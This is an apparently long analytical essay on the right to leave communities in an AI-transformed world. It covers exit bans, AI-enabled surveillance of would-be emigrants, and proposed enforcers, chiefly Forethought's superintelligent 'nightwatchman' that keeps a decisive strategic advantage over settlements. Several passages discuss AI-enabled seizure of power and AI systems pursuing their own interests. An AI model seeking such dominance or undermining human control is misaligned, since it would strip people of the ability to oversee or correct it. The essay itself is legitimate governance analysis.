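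Russian conscription offices could once have used the ban on leaving to keep a man in the country for a long time by setting a distant date for him to appear. According to Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025), a change to the law in November 2025 requires the date to fall within 30 days of the summons appearing in the register. The government could remove that limit as easily as it imposed it. Adding a name to a register costs almost nothing, whereas North Korea has to feed and supervise thousands of guards. But a register stops only people who show their papers at a border post, so a ruler who wants to hold people determined enough to walk through a forest at night also needs a guarded frontier.

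### Reaching people who have left

Rulers can sometimes reach people even after they have left the country. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, recorded 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments directly and physically pursued critics abroad, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. Their organisation, Freedom House, has recorded 1,375 incidents since 2014, and at least 54 governments have tried to silence exiles. The 2025 count includes only cases that came to light, and it leaves out threats made by phone or against relatives at home. But these incidents affect very few of the world's emigrants. They matter mainly to people who keep criticising the government they left, and to others who are frightened by what happens to those critics.

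In most of these cases, the rulers needed another government's help. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after more than ten years in detention, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that sending them back avoided "retaliation from China." The weaker islands in Kukathas's Federation could also have to choose between returning people who fled and risking retaliation from a stronger island.

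Governments also misuse Interpol, the organisation through which the world's police forces share information. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 of the 2025 incidents to Interpol notices. Interpol generally assumes that a member state's request is justified. Each year, a team of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 requests for Red Notices, its best-known alert. Leaked documents showed that Interpol approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks on them.

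### What AI adds

Few of these controls need AI. Ordinary software can check whether a conscript's name is in the Russian register, and it can compare passport, travel and household records across databases, as Song and Guan expect Chinese officials to do. One documented system in Xinjiang goes further. Police there have combined data from phones, checkpoints and cameras, some of which recognise faces, to pick out people for questioning. Most other claims about AI and exit are predictions, and they are stronger for some parts of a journey than for others.

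At present, rulers usually learn of people's plans to leave from informers. An AI system could look for signs of such plans in messages, searches and bank records. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning to leave, and the system identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would list 9,000 planners and 99,900 other people, so only about one in twelve people on the list would be planning to leave. The list would be nearly useless to a government that had to arrest everyone on it, but a government that only had to add the names to an exit register could use it straight away. Most of the people wrongly listed would never find out unless they tried to travel.

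Planning an escape usually means talking to someone. A former North Korean secret police officer told Human Rights Watch that he and his relatives kept their calls to five minutes and asked only harmless questions, because of constant surveillance. Human listeners can follow only a fraction of a country's calls closely, but AI can transcribe and search far more of them and might notice that a family has begun to talk in code. AI cannot read well-encrypted messages, but a ruler can ban encrypted apps and have police inspect phones, as North Korea already does.

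People travelling without permission have often relied on officials to let them through. One North Korean trader took the train without a permit by handing inspectors her identity card with money or cigarettes hidden underneath. A facial recognition camera could not be bribed this way, and it could alert the police in the next town. At the border, cameras, drones and motion sensors could let a small team watch a stretch that now needs hundreds of guards. This is among the safer predictions, because detecting a person in an empty buffer zone is much easier than guessing what someone intends.

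AI could also help a ruler find exiles by searching photographs or following what they write in many languages, but rulers often know where exiles are already. China knew for years where the 40 Uyghurs were, but it needed Thailand to agree to hand them over. AI doesn't remove the need for that agreement, although a government made rich or powerful by AI would have more to offer or threaten.

Small improvements in control at each stage of leaving could have a large combined effect. In an invented example, a person has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of five stages: planning, communicating, travelling, crossing and staying safe afterwards. If the chances are independent, the whole attempt succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If AI cuts each chance to 60 per cent, only 8 per cent of attempts succeed, and many people will not try. Rulers therefore do not need a perfect system, and East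 Germany's rulers put up with a few hundred escapes a year.

### Help for people who want to leave

AI can help people trying to leave in the same way. In the example, if this help raised each chance from 60 to 80 per cent, the overall rate would rise back to 33 per cent.

Some of that assistance already exists. A chatbot can translate a visa form, explain another country's asylum rules and teach its language. It could have told Meliha that women live differently elsewhere. For the grandmother who speaks only one language, cheap and reliable translation would remove some of the difficulty of leaving. Some AI models also run on a phone without an internet connection, so people could pass them around on memory cards, as North Koreans have done with South Korean films.

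These advantages depend on who controls the AI that people can use. A ruler who allows only approved assistants can have them report anyone who asks about emigration, which would make them much more effective informers than neighbours. North Korea can sentence people to death for distributing foreign films, and it is unlikely to be more lenient about foreign chatbots. Escape routes suggested by a widely available model would also be hard to keep secret, because the ruler can ask it the same questions.

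AI is likely to be most useful to people trying to leave where the government is not trying very hard to stop them and the main obstacles are ignorance, language and paperwork. A large share of the people who would like to leave a community are in this position, including many in the religious groups that Okin wrote about. AI is likely to help less where people are held behind a guarded border, because their main obstacle is force.

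The best hope for people whose rulers forbid them to leave has been that human guards are unreliable. Guards take bribes, neglect their work and sometimes want to leave themselves. In early 2021, North Korea reportedly locked down two counties for more than a month, partly because a soldier and his girlfriend, whom other soldiers shot, had tried to escape to China.

Automated guards would ease that problem for a ruler. A route that depends on bribing every official along it fails if a machine that cannot be bribed replaces even one of them. Even without armed machines, AI could watch the human guards by checking camera footage for a soldier who left his post or a wall made of painted logs. Machines do break down, and outsiders can hack or fool them. They also need technicians, who can take bribes. But a few dozen technicians and commanders are much easier to pay well and watch closely than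 20,000 conscripts.

Human guards can also refuse to act. On 9 November 1989, after a confused announcement about new travel rules, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, and the officer in charge opened the gate without orders. An automated gate would have stayed shut until someone authorized to open it gave the command.

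## Whether leavers keep bargaining power and have somewhere to go

Rulers who can seal a border still have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. So far, they have needed people's labour, taxes and ability to fight, which they lose when people leave. East Germany stopped workers from leaving but let pensioners go. If machines do the work and the fighting, a ruler may lose almost nothing when people leave. Departures would then put little pressure on rulers, but they would also have less reason to prevent people from leaving.

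### How departures restrain governments

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout set out the best-known model of governments competing for residents. He argued that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live. Parents move to a town with high taxes and good schools, and a childless couple picks a cheaper one. Tiebout was responding to the many economists who doubted that a government could learn how much people valued parks or policing, since anyone can understate their interest and let others pay.

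The model relies on strong assumptions. People can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Everyone lives on dividends, so jobs do not tie anyone to a place. The model also assumes that each mix of services costs least per person at a certain number of residents, and that towns try to attract or lose people to reach that number.

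*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out the usual conclusion that wasteful or greedy local governments lose out to better ones, as bad firms do, and that new jurisdictions form for people whose tastes the existing ones neglect. Few people know what every town offers, but *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, argues that a small group of informed movers can keep governments competitive for everyone, much as careful shoppers keep prices down for careless ones. This works only where everyone lives under the same rules, as the engineer and her grandmother did in the simple model.

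Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, studied whether mass emigration from nineteenth-century Sweden to the United States changed politics at home. Poverty might cause both emigration and unrest, so simply comparing districts would have been misleading. They instead used severe local frosts, which set off a first wave of departures in the 1860s. A frost pushed more people overseas where the trip to a port was cheap, so the combination of frost and travel costs let them estimate the effect of several decades of emigration separately from other causes. Where more people left, more of those who stayed joined the labour movement, went on strike and voted, and welfare spending rose.

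Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that workers with contacts in America could find jobs there, which strengthened their position against Swedish employers and made organising less risky. That fits Clark, Golder and Golder's claim that voice works because people can exit.

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes this finding. In a comment summarised in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), he found that the results did not hold when he chose different control variables, calculated the statistical uncertainty in a way he considered valid, or measured emigration differently. The Swedish case is therefore suggestive at best. Sweden also had a parliament, whereas a harsher ruler can jail strikers.

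An autocrat who depends on his people in general may still be glad to lose the discontented ones. In 1980, for example, after some 10,000 Cubans who wanted to leave had crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro's government opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 people sailed to the United States within six months. Castro stayed in power for more than twenty-five years afterwards, though he might have done so even if they had not left.

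### When rulers stop needing people

William MacAskill expects AI to weaken this dependence drastically. In an overview for Forethought, he writes that human labour will soon become worthless once AI can do everything people can, and that a single person could in principle control the military and the whole economy through loyal AI systems. In his longer essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), he warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for production or defence.

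In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a citizen's threat to leave works only on a government that depends on her. When machines do the work, produce the revenue and fight, the government loses almost nothing if she leaves, so threatening to go gains her nothing, even if she would have a good life elsewhere. Voice weakens too, because strikes and mutinies lose their force when the government doesn't need workers or soldiers.

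In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to the state's income. They predict that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". They compare these states to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and need little from their people.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a legal and philosophical case for ordinary liberal institutions, Goldstein and Salib reply that the economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of rentier states applies to income from abroad that only a few people are needed to collect. In a Gulf oil state, the government owns the oil. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax those owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Even if one company owned all the AI labour, an elected government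 could tax it heavily or take it over, because the voters who would gain would far outnumber the owners. Norway's government still answers to its voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI wealth must make every government indifferent to its citizens. But the power to shut down production belongs to people who own AI, and someone with neither an AI system nor a useful skill has nothing to withhold. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely, but that assumes voters already have enough power to insist on it. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. An island under a monarch or a council of priests would start from a much worse position, and an archipelago is meant to allow such islands.

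Goldstein and Salib also consider whether rulers would still fear revolt. They suggest that new technology may give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might press a ruler for a share of the wealth. Either could restrain a ruler. But a ruler who fears that any subject could build a weapon has as much reason to watch people closely as to please them, and the AI systems may bargain only for themselves.

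They have a stronger case for doubting that human work must lose all its value. Even if AI were better at every task, it might be so much more valuable in some tasks that it made economic sense to leave the others to people, and many customers may prefer a human nurse or musician. Wages could still collapse if AI systems needed the same scarce resources that keep people alive, such as land and energy.

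Some communities also need members for reasons other than production. A monastery cannot continue without monks, even if robots do all the work. Departures would still restrain the leaders of a congregation, a commune or a village of friends. They would do least to restrain a government that mainly cares about power over territory, which is also the kind of government most likely to have an army.

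### Who would still keep people in

A ruler with no use for people's work has less reason to stop them from leaving. In the earlier Patchwork example, guards cost the owners 5 a year for each trapped resident. If AI did all the work and the residents earned nothing, the owners would gain nothing by paying for guards. Residents might then still be able to escape, even though the threat to leave would no longer put pressure on the owners.

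But the same technology also makes guarding cheaper. If AI cut the cost from 5 to 0.05, even a ruler who only slightly preferred to keep people in could afford to do so. Whether people can leave would then depend less on economics and more on what rulers want.

Rulers who believe that people who leave lose their souls have the same reason to stop them whether or not the economy needs workers. Rulers who care about prestige may see a mass departure as a public humiliation. Some people enjoy having subjects, and obedient machines may not satisfy them. These motives are especially dangerous because they can give rulers a reason to hold an entire population.

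Secrecy and hostage-taking usually affect fewer people. A ruler might refuse to release anyone who knows the weak points of its weapons or AI systems. China's new rules already allow exit bans over some breaches of technology controls. If machines do most of the sensitive work, few people will know such secrets. Hostages are more useful to a ruler the more outsiders care about them. A ruler can hold an exile's family to keep the exile quiet, or stop a whole city's people from leaving because a stronger neighbour would hesitate to bomb them.

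Rulers may also expel people they no longer need, perhaps to use the land for data centres. A right to leave does not protect people from being expelled.

An optimist can answer that abundance would leave rulers with little to lose by being tolerant. Much of the worst treatment in history had a material motive. Russian nobles kept serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task) would need neither forced labour nor other people's resources, and might have no rivals to fear. If it took a thousandth of the ruler's income to keep every subject in comfort, or to give a generous gift to anyone who wanted to leave, even a slightly kind ruler would do it.

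That is plausible for rulers driven mainly by greed, but less so for zealots. From 1609, Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity, even though landlords in Valencia lost much of their workforce. The crown accepted a heavy economic loss for religious unity and security, and greater wealth would have made that loss easier to bear.

Abundance also does less to make rulers tolerant when they compete with each other. A ruler who faces armed rivals may think that spending on people leaves less for defence. Great wealth also doesn't satisfy everyone, since someone who wants as many stars as possible, and values the last as much as the first, loses something by leaving even one to other people. The optimist may still be right about most rulers, but an archipelago needs protection against the rest.

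### Why communities may refuse newcomers

The right to leave helps only if another community lets the leaver in. At present, many communities admit newcomers because they want workers. Tiebout's model includes this motive, since towns below their ideal size compete for residents. When people's work has no market value, communities lose this motive and newcomers become an expense.

Suppose a democratic community of 100,000 people owns AI systems that earn $10 billion a year and divides the money equally, so each member receives $100,000. If it admits 10,000 newcomers with the same rights, each share falls to about $90,900. If 10,000 members leave instead, each share rises to about $111,100. Even if the members are kind and well governed, they gain when someone leaves and lose when someone joins. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's institutional case, because voting can protect a community's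 members from the owners of AI but doesn't protect outsiders who want to join.

Many philosophers think a community is entitled to refuse newcomers. Axelsen's *Members Only* describes their argument, which starts from ordinary associations. A married couple may keep a third person out of their marriage, and a religious group that had to admit atheists could no longer organise itself around its faith. Christopher Wellman extends the argument to states. He argues that it would be wrong for the European Union to force Slovenia to join, because Slovenians are entitled to decide whom they associate with. He thinks they are equally entitled to turn away migrants.

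Axelsen accepts that a state's freedom of association matters, but argues that excluding people is only one part of that freedom. Someone whom a church or political party rejects can found another with like-minded people, but someone whom a state rejects cannot, largely because existing states have already claimed most habitable land. People also become citizens at birth without being able to decline, and would be stateless if they gave up their citizenship without acquiring another. When a rich state turns an outsider away, it therefore protects its members' freedom of association at the expense of the outsider's.

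The argument applies directly to an archipelago. An island's right to refuse newcomers is easy to defend while empty islands remain, because the people it rejects can settle elsewhere, but much harder once every island has an owner.

Wellman and others reply that rich states can meet their duties to poor foreigners by sending help instead of admitting them. Such help might be adequate against poverty, but it does little for someone oppressed by her ruler, who may confiscate it or use it to pay the guards. Money can protect her only if she owns it and can take it with her when she leaves.

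### Wealth, land or a duty to admit

One remedy is to give every person a share of the world's AI wealth that moves with them. Such shares might become very large. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the government pays every citizen a dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Losing this payment by moving abroad would be an enormous exit cost, like losing the local pensions that Hope and Ludlow worry about, whereas keeping it would make people welcome almost anywhere.

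A portable share, which people keep when they leave, would also restore some of the pressure on rulers. Suppose a common fund pays each of a community's 100,000 members $100,000 a year, and the community taxes this at 10 per cent, collecting $1 billion. If 20,000 people leave, it loses $200 million a year, so its rulers have a reason to keep members happy even if none of them works. Tiebout's assumption that everyone lives on dividends, one of his least realistic in 1956, would be nearly true.

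But the share would again give a bad ruler a reason to keep people from leaving, as would any payment that makes people valuable to the place where they live. If the ruler closed the border and raised the tax to 50 per cent, the community would collect $5 billion. The fund could discourage this by paying people only when they collected the money in person on neutral ground. The ruler would then have to let them travel or go without the tax, but could still keep their children at home to make sure they came back.

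The fund would also need a rule for new people. If every new person received an equal share, a community could enrich itself by having many children or, in time, by copying digital minds. Goldstein and Salib raise the same problem about votes, which AI systems could easily multiply. Setting aside a fixed amount for each existing person would prevent this, but people born later would depend on whatever their parents chose to leave them.

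Another remedy is to reserve territory for people who want to found a community. This would answer Axelsen's complaint, because people rejected by every state could form their own. Little suitable land remains on Earth, so most proposals involve territory in space. MacAskill warns that whoever reaches space resources first may keep them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on Earth, and a country that captured much of it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority. He suggests delaying large claims to these resources until governments agree on how to divide them.

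Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who owns resources at the start. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade tends to move resources to whoever can make the best use of them, and an owner who demands too high a price encourages others to invent substitutes. They expect private claims of moderate size to work better than common ownership, even if those claims go to whoever arrives first.

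Goldstein and Salib's argument is about efficient use, but a person looking for refuge needs something else. Trade moves land to people who can pay for it, which is little help to someone with no money and no saleable skill. Inventors may find a substitute for oil more easily than for a place to live. The American government broke up Standard Oil by law, as they acknowledge, and no comparable authority yet exists in space. Territory reserved for refuge would have to stay reserved even when a richer buyer could use it more productively.

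Founding a new settlement also takes more than territory. A family that flees at night cannot build a self-sufficient settlement, even with capable machines, and may not want to live alone. Such families need an existing community to take them in, so a third remedy is to give communities a duty to admit people who leave elsewhere.

If every island had to admit the same number of people, the duty would destroy some of the communities it was meant to serve. If a million people had to leave a collapsing state and 500 islands divided them equally, each would receive 2,000. That many arrivals would hardly change a city of five million, but they would overwhelm an abbey with 300 monks, and it could not continue as an abbey. A fairer rule would let each island choose between admitting people in proportion to its size and paying for places elsewhere. Alexander's capital, which admits everyone, could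 then provide the places, and the islands could keep their own membership rules.

The quality of the refuge would matter a great deal, because a crowded camp would do little to improve anyone's alternative to staying. Islands that wanted few arrivals would have an incentive to underfund it. A portable share would help, because people who brought their own income would cost the refuge little and could eventually persuade other communities to take them.

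### The dispute over AI 2040

These remedies depend heavily on what people may do with their shares. One example is the recent argument about who should own the stars in *AI 2040*, the scenario with the large dividend. AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of much of the universe, though everyone remains very rich by today's standards.

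*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the poorer people in this world would lose far more than luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy could eventually determine how long a mind can keep running. Someone with one galaxy might therefore live only a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies. Many sold their shares cheaply, and a few buyers gained control within a decade.

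Others doubt that sales would go so far. A commenter in the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that each person would receive about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, so all the money on Earth might not buy out more than a small minority, even if most people cared little about their claims. Property itself might not survive. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that benevolent superintelligences would level out human inequalities. A participant in *On Owning Galaxies* replies that companies are training AI to follow their specifications, which is very different from training it to redistribute all wealth.

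For people who might need to leave, the number of separate owners matters more than how rich the richest are. Suppose each owner independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to take in strangers who bring nothing. With 1,000 owners, at least one would almost certainly be willing. With five, the chance is only about 5 per cent. Real owners would influence one another, and a powerful one could threaten those who offered refuge, so even 1,000 might give less protection than this suggests. Someone who has sold their claim can live only where an owner allows it, and has nothing to offer in return. They may be rich at home but still be guaranteed very little if their money depends on the ruler they want to escape.

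The essay on LessWrong proposes to prevent this by making the claims impossible to sell, lease for long periods or use as security for a loan. It compares the rule to bans on selling organs or oneself into slavery. It would also leave most of space unallocated for now, assigning only the first thousand light years and leaving each further shell to some later open competition or civic process. *AI 2040* contains a milder version, in which 10 per cent of resources might be distributed now, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium. Later rounds would give people born into poverty another chance and let everyone correct mistakes made in earlier rounds. One reader objects that people could copy themselves to collect more, and the essay's author suggests counting all copies as one person.

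A claim to territory that nobody can sell protects exit better than one that people can lose in a bad bargain, because its owner never needs an invitation to live there. But it does little for someone who cannot reach the territory. A woman trapped on a harsh island may need a ship today far more than a galaxy in a million years, and a complete ban on sales would stop her from trading the galaxy for the ship. A better rule might let people spend the income from a claim, or exchange the claim for an equally protected home nearby, but not give up their last place to go.

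## Who would enforce exit and what would limit the enforcer

A protected place to go is of little use to people whose ruler will not let them leave. They need an enforcer that can overcome the ruler. But an enforcer strong enough to make any community let people leave is also strong enough to rule all the communities, and nobody could move out of its reach.

How dangerous a guarantor of exit rights is depends on how military strength is distributed. Suppose a hundred communities each have one unit of strength and the guarantor has ten. The guarantor can force any one community to open its border, but the communities could still defeat it together if it began giving them orders. If one community instead had 200 units, the guarantor would need more than 200 to open that border, and the other 99 could no longer restrain it. So a guarantor can be both useful and safe only while no community is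 far stronger than the rest and the communities can join forces before the guarantor stops them. Superintelligence could undermine both conditions by making one community far stronger than the others and by letting a guarantor detect an alliance against it before the members had agreed on anything.

Besides an army like UniGov's, the main candidates for enforcing exit are a treaty among states, a balance of power among communities, and an AI system with a fixed and narrow task. The people who proposed them mostly had war and catastrophe in mind, so each would need some adapting to protect exit.

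### A treaty among states

The deal in *AI 2040* shows how much states might enforce without trusting each other. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries inspect. AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because few companies make them, most are in enormous data centres and the rest can be traced through sales records. Each country can then check that the other is not secretly training dangerous AI.

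People who want to leave are harder to find than AI chips. Inspectors could look for walls and ask to see exit registers, but they may be unable to tell a woman whose family has threatened her from one who is happy at home. States also have less reason to enforce exit rights than limits on AI, because a secret AI project endangers people in every other country, while denying a dissident a passport endangers nobody abroad. Many of the governments that would have to sign an agreement already stop their critics from travelling.

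Treaties also lapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* therefore proposes a deal meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, but a right to leave would need to be enforced indefinitely.

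*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that new institutions expire unless their members renew them, citing Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. The short first term helped persuade other countries to join. A similar expiry clause would make governments more willing to sign a treaty on exit, but it would also let a ruler who wanted to close the border wait until the treaty expired.

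Who judges violations is a further problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project, objects that the deal it criticizes bans a way of training AI if most nations think it unsafe, with each nation's vote weighted by its bargaining power. The critique argues that real agreements are supposed to limit what the strong can do, but this one mainly determines where they apply their strength. If states judged exit cases in the same way, small countries would have to open their borders, while the largest could vote itself an exception.

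### A balance of power among communities

If no one can be trusted with supreme force, it may be better for nobody to have it. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this idea to superintelligences that want to take as much as they can from people. He argues that even these would hold back under surprisingly weak conditions. Competition limits what a superintelligence takes if people can flee to its rivals, and even one without rivals has a reason not to ruin people, because it has an interest in what they produce.

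Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A monopolist does best with a tax of 50 per cent, which yields it 25 units and leaves people 25. A rival that charged only 10 per cent would collect 9 units and leave people 81. If people can move, they will go to the rival unless the monopolist matches its offer.

Both of Thompson's restraints depend on people producing something worth taking. Once machines do the work, rivals would compete for people only if those people brought something else, such as a portable share of the world's wealth.

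The competition also depends on people being able to leave, which a guarantor is supposed to ensure. Rivalry sometimes helps people leave. West Germany took in East Germans and paid for the release of prisoners, partly because it was competing with the East German government. But rulers who fear one another may also do each other favours, as Thailand did when it sent 40 Uyghurs back to China. A pact among rulers to return everyone who fled would abolish exit without changing the balance of power.

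Better defences would make the position of captives worse. If conditions are defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, there is less reason to fear a world ruler. But a closed community is then also safe from rescuers, even if its neighbours know exactly what goes on inside. Kukathas's Federation forbade neighbours to break in, and strong defences would keep them out even if the rules allowed it.

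Avi Parrack, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, long opposed any government of space for fear of tyranny and permanent rules. Parrack has since become more favourable to the idea, partly because preventing catastrophe now looks more important and defence dominance does not seem enough to prevent it.

### Why punishment would come too late

The most detailed proposal for an AI guarantor is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), named after Nozick's minimal or "nightwatchman" state. It concerns a future in which people send probes to settle other stars, and it rejects the idea that settlers could be left to govern themselves.

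On Earth, a government can punish people after they break the law, but the distances in space rule this out. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, millions of years might pass before civilisations in nearby galaxies learned of it and prepared a response. Punishing the aggressor would take a lot of resources, so each civilisation would probably prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, such as the voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The star nearest to the sun is more than four light-years away, so a captive there who radioed Earth for help would wait over eight years for an answer and longer for a ship.

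Forethought accepts that defence dominance could let most settlements live in peace, but lists three ways a single settlement could still do enormous harm. It could race to seize resources and burn much of what it seized to travel faster. It could destroy everything within its reach, if physics allows that, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Or it could create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, behind defences that no outsider could break.

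Rare disasters become likely when there are enough places for them to happen. If each star system had a one-in-a-million chance of creating such suffering, about ten in every ten million systems would create it. Forethought expects people to settle billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. It concludes that some settlements are statistically bound to go wrong, unless the disaster in question is physically impossible, which may be true of vacuum decay.

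### What the nightwatchman would do

Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, called the nightwatchman, so that an enforcer is in place before it is needed. Slow or simple probes could be exempt, but the rule would have to take effect before the first dangerous probe left, because a nightwatchman that set out later might never catch up or might arrive too weak to take control.

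In the new settlement, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any opposition. To keep that lead, it would have to monitor industrial growth and check that every new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with them. It would also audit how people used computers and other resources. Probes could leave for further stars only if they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against wasteful racing.

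The nightwatchman would enforce a short code that required people to respect property rights and forbade them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. It might also enforce contracts between distant star systems, if the parties wanted it to, and perhaps collect taxes for shared purposes such as research. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves however they liked. Forethought hopes it would need to watch only large-scale industry, not each individual.

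Legitimate authorities could update the rules by sending a message to every nightwatchman, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition or scientists discovered another way to destroy the universe. But as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre, and their nightwatchmen will go on enforcing the last rules they received.

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, should be well below one. With billions of galaxies and millions of systems in each, there would be at least 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each could have at most a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing, which is far lower than that of any existing institution or machine.

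Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The scheme would itself lock in some rules for a very long time. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people evade or rewrite it. The surveillance would make the future worse for anyone who values privacy or self-government. If all the nightwatchmen shared a fault, every settlement would be in trouble at once, because none could resist its nightwatchman.

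Different designs would reduce that last risk but create another. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, using one design everywhere leaves a 1 per cent chance that every settlement is unguarded. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are faulty is negligible, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to nearly 10 per cent. Using ten designs is therefore worse if a single unguarded settlement could destroy everything.

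Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlement was complete and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, since a disaster in one could then no longer spread. Forethought admits that this would do nothing about suffering inside a galaxy. The shutdown would not help captives either.

### What the code leaves out

The code does not include a right to leave. A ruler who kept a thousand people behind a fence would destroy nothing and would cause far less than astronomical suffering. The ruler might violate their property rights if the code counted people as owning themselves, but Forethought does not say whether it does.

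Some of the rules could work against people trying to escape. If the ruler owns every ship in the settlement, a nightwatchman that protects property has to stop a runaway from taking one. If a company on Earth paid for her journey in return for a promise to stay for life, and both sides asked the nightwatchman to enforce that promise, it would make her stay. Bader found the same conflict between contracts and exit in Nozick's theory. The nightwatchman also decides which probes may leave the system, but it has no instruction to let people out.

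Adding a right to leave would change the job a good deal.

| | Forethought's code | With a right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to observe | Large factories, powerful computers and spacecraft | Whether each person wants to go, and what happens to those who ask |
| How often it acts | Rarely, to prevent a catastrophe | Whenever someone is held back |
| What it has to provide | Perhaps some public goods | Transport and somewhere to live |
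| What one failure could cost | Possibly the universe | The freedom of one community's captives |

The last row shows one respect in which exit is easier to protect. A nightwatchman that succeeded 99 times out of 100 would be a disaster as a defence against vacuum decay, but one that opened 99 borders out of 100 would be a great improvement on having no guarantor. Using several designs would also make more sense for protecting exit. A fault in a single shared design might trap everyone, but if there were ten designs and one proved faulty, people under the other nine could still leave.

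Finding out who wants to go is the hardest part. Suppose 50 of a community's 10,000 members want to leave. If they have to visit an embassy to say so, the ruler can identify them by watching the door. If the AI speaks privately with every member for half an hour each year, having the conversation doesn't reveal who wants to leave. These conversations would take 5,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about three human officials but trivial for a superintelligence. Members who said they wanted to leave could go at once, before anyone had time to threaten them.

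Some people would still say they don't want to leave because they fear for a brother or a child. The AI would have to ask those relatives too, let them leave together if they all wished, and keep checking how the community treated relatives who stayed. Each step is reasonable, but together they would involve the AI in every family's private life, which Forethought hoped to avoid.

The AI would also need rules for departures that someone has grounds to oppose. A thief may want to escape punishment, and a parent may want to take a child whom the other parent wants to keep. If the AI settled all these disputes, its task would not be narrow. If it left them to local courts, a ruler could accuse everyone who tried to leave of theft. A compromise would be to let the accused travel to neutral ground and have the case heard there, so that an accusation could delay a departure but not prevent it.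 Children would remain a difficult case, because someone has to decide the age at which their own choice counts.

For a digital mind, leaving would mean moving to a computer that the ruler does not control and erasing any copy left behind, since that copy would still be captive. Enforcing this right might require little extra surveillance, because Forethought's nightwatchman would already be auditing powerful computers for suffering. It would have to audit them from close by, since Forethought notes that from space, a computer running one kind of mind would look about the same as one running another.

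### Banning harms or asking people

*AI 2040* relies mainly on prohibitions. Its plan for governing space, where a passing remark gave Forethought the idea of the nightwatchman, includes rules against slavery and torture. The part headed "Mitigating downside risks" discusses who should choose and revise such rules. According to Forethought, the plan considers both markets and democratic votes for deciding which acts are harmful enough to prevent.

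In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the rules against slavery and torture would still bind those groups, and that "you might enforce some kind of exit rights," though the scenario did not specify this. The same reader thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. The objector answered that such laws were neither well defined nor nearly sufficient. The reply was that the obvious alternative to living and letting live was an all-out struggle over whose beliefs would control the future, and that religious toleration had worked better than most other arrangements people had tried.

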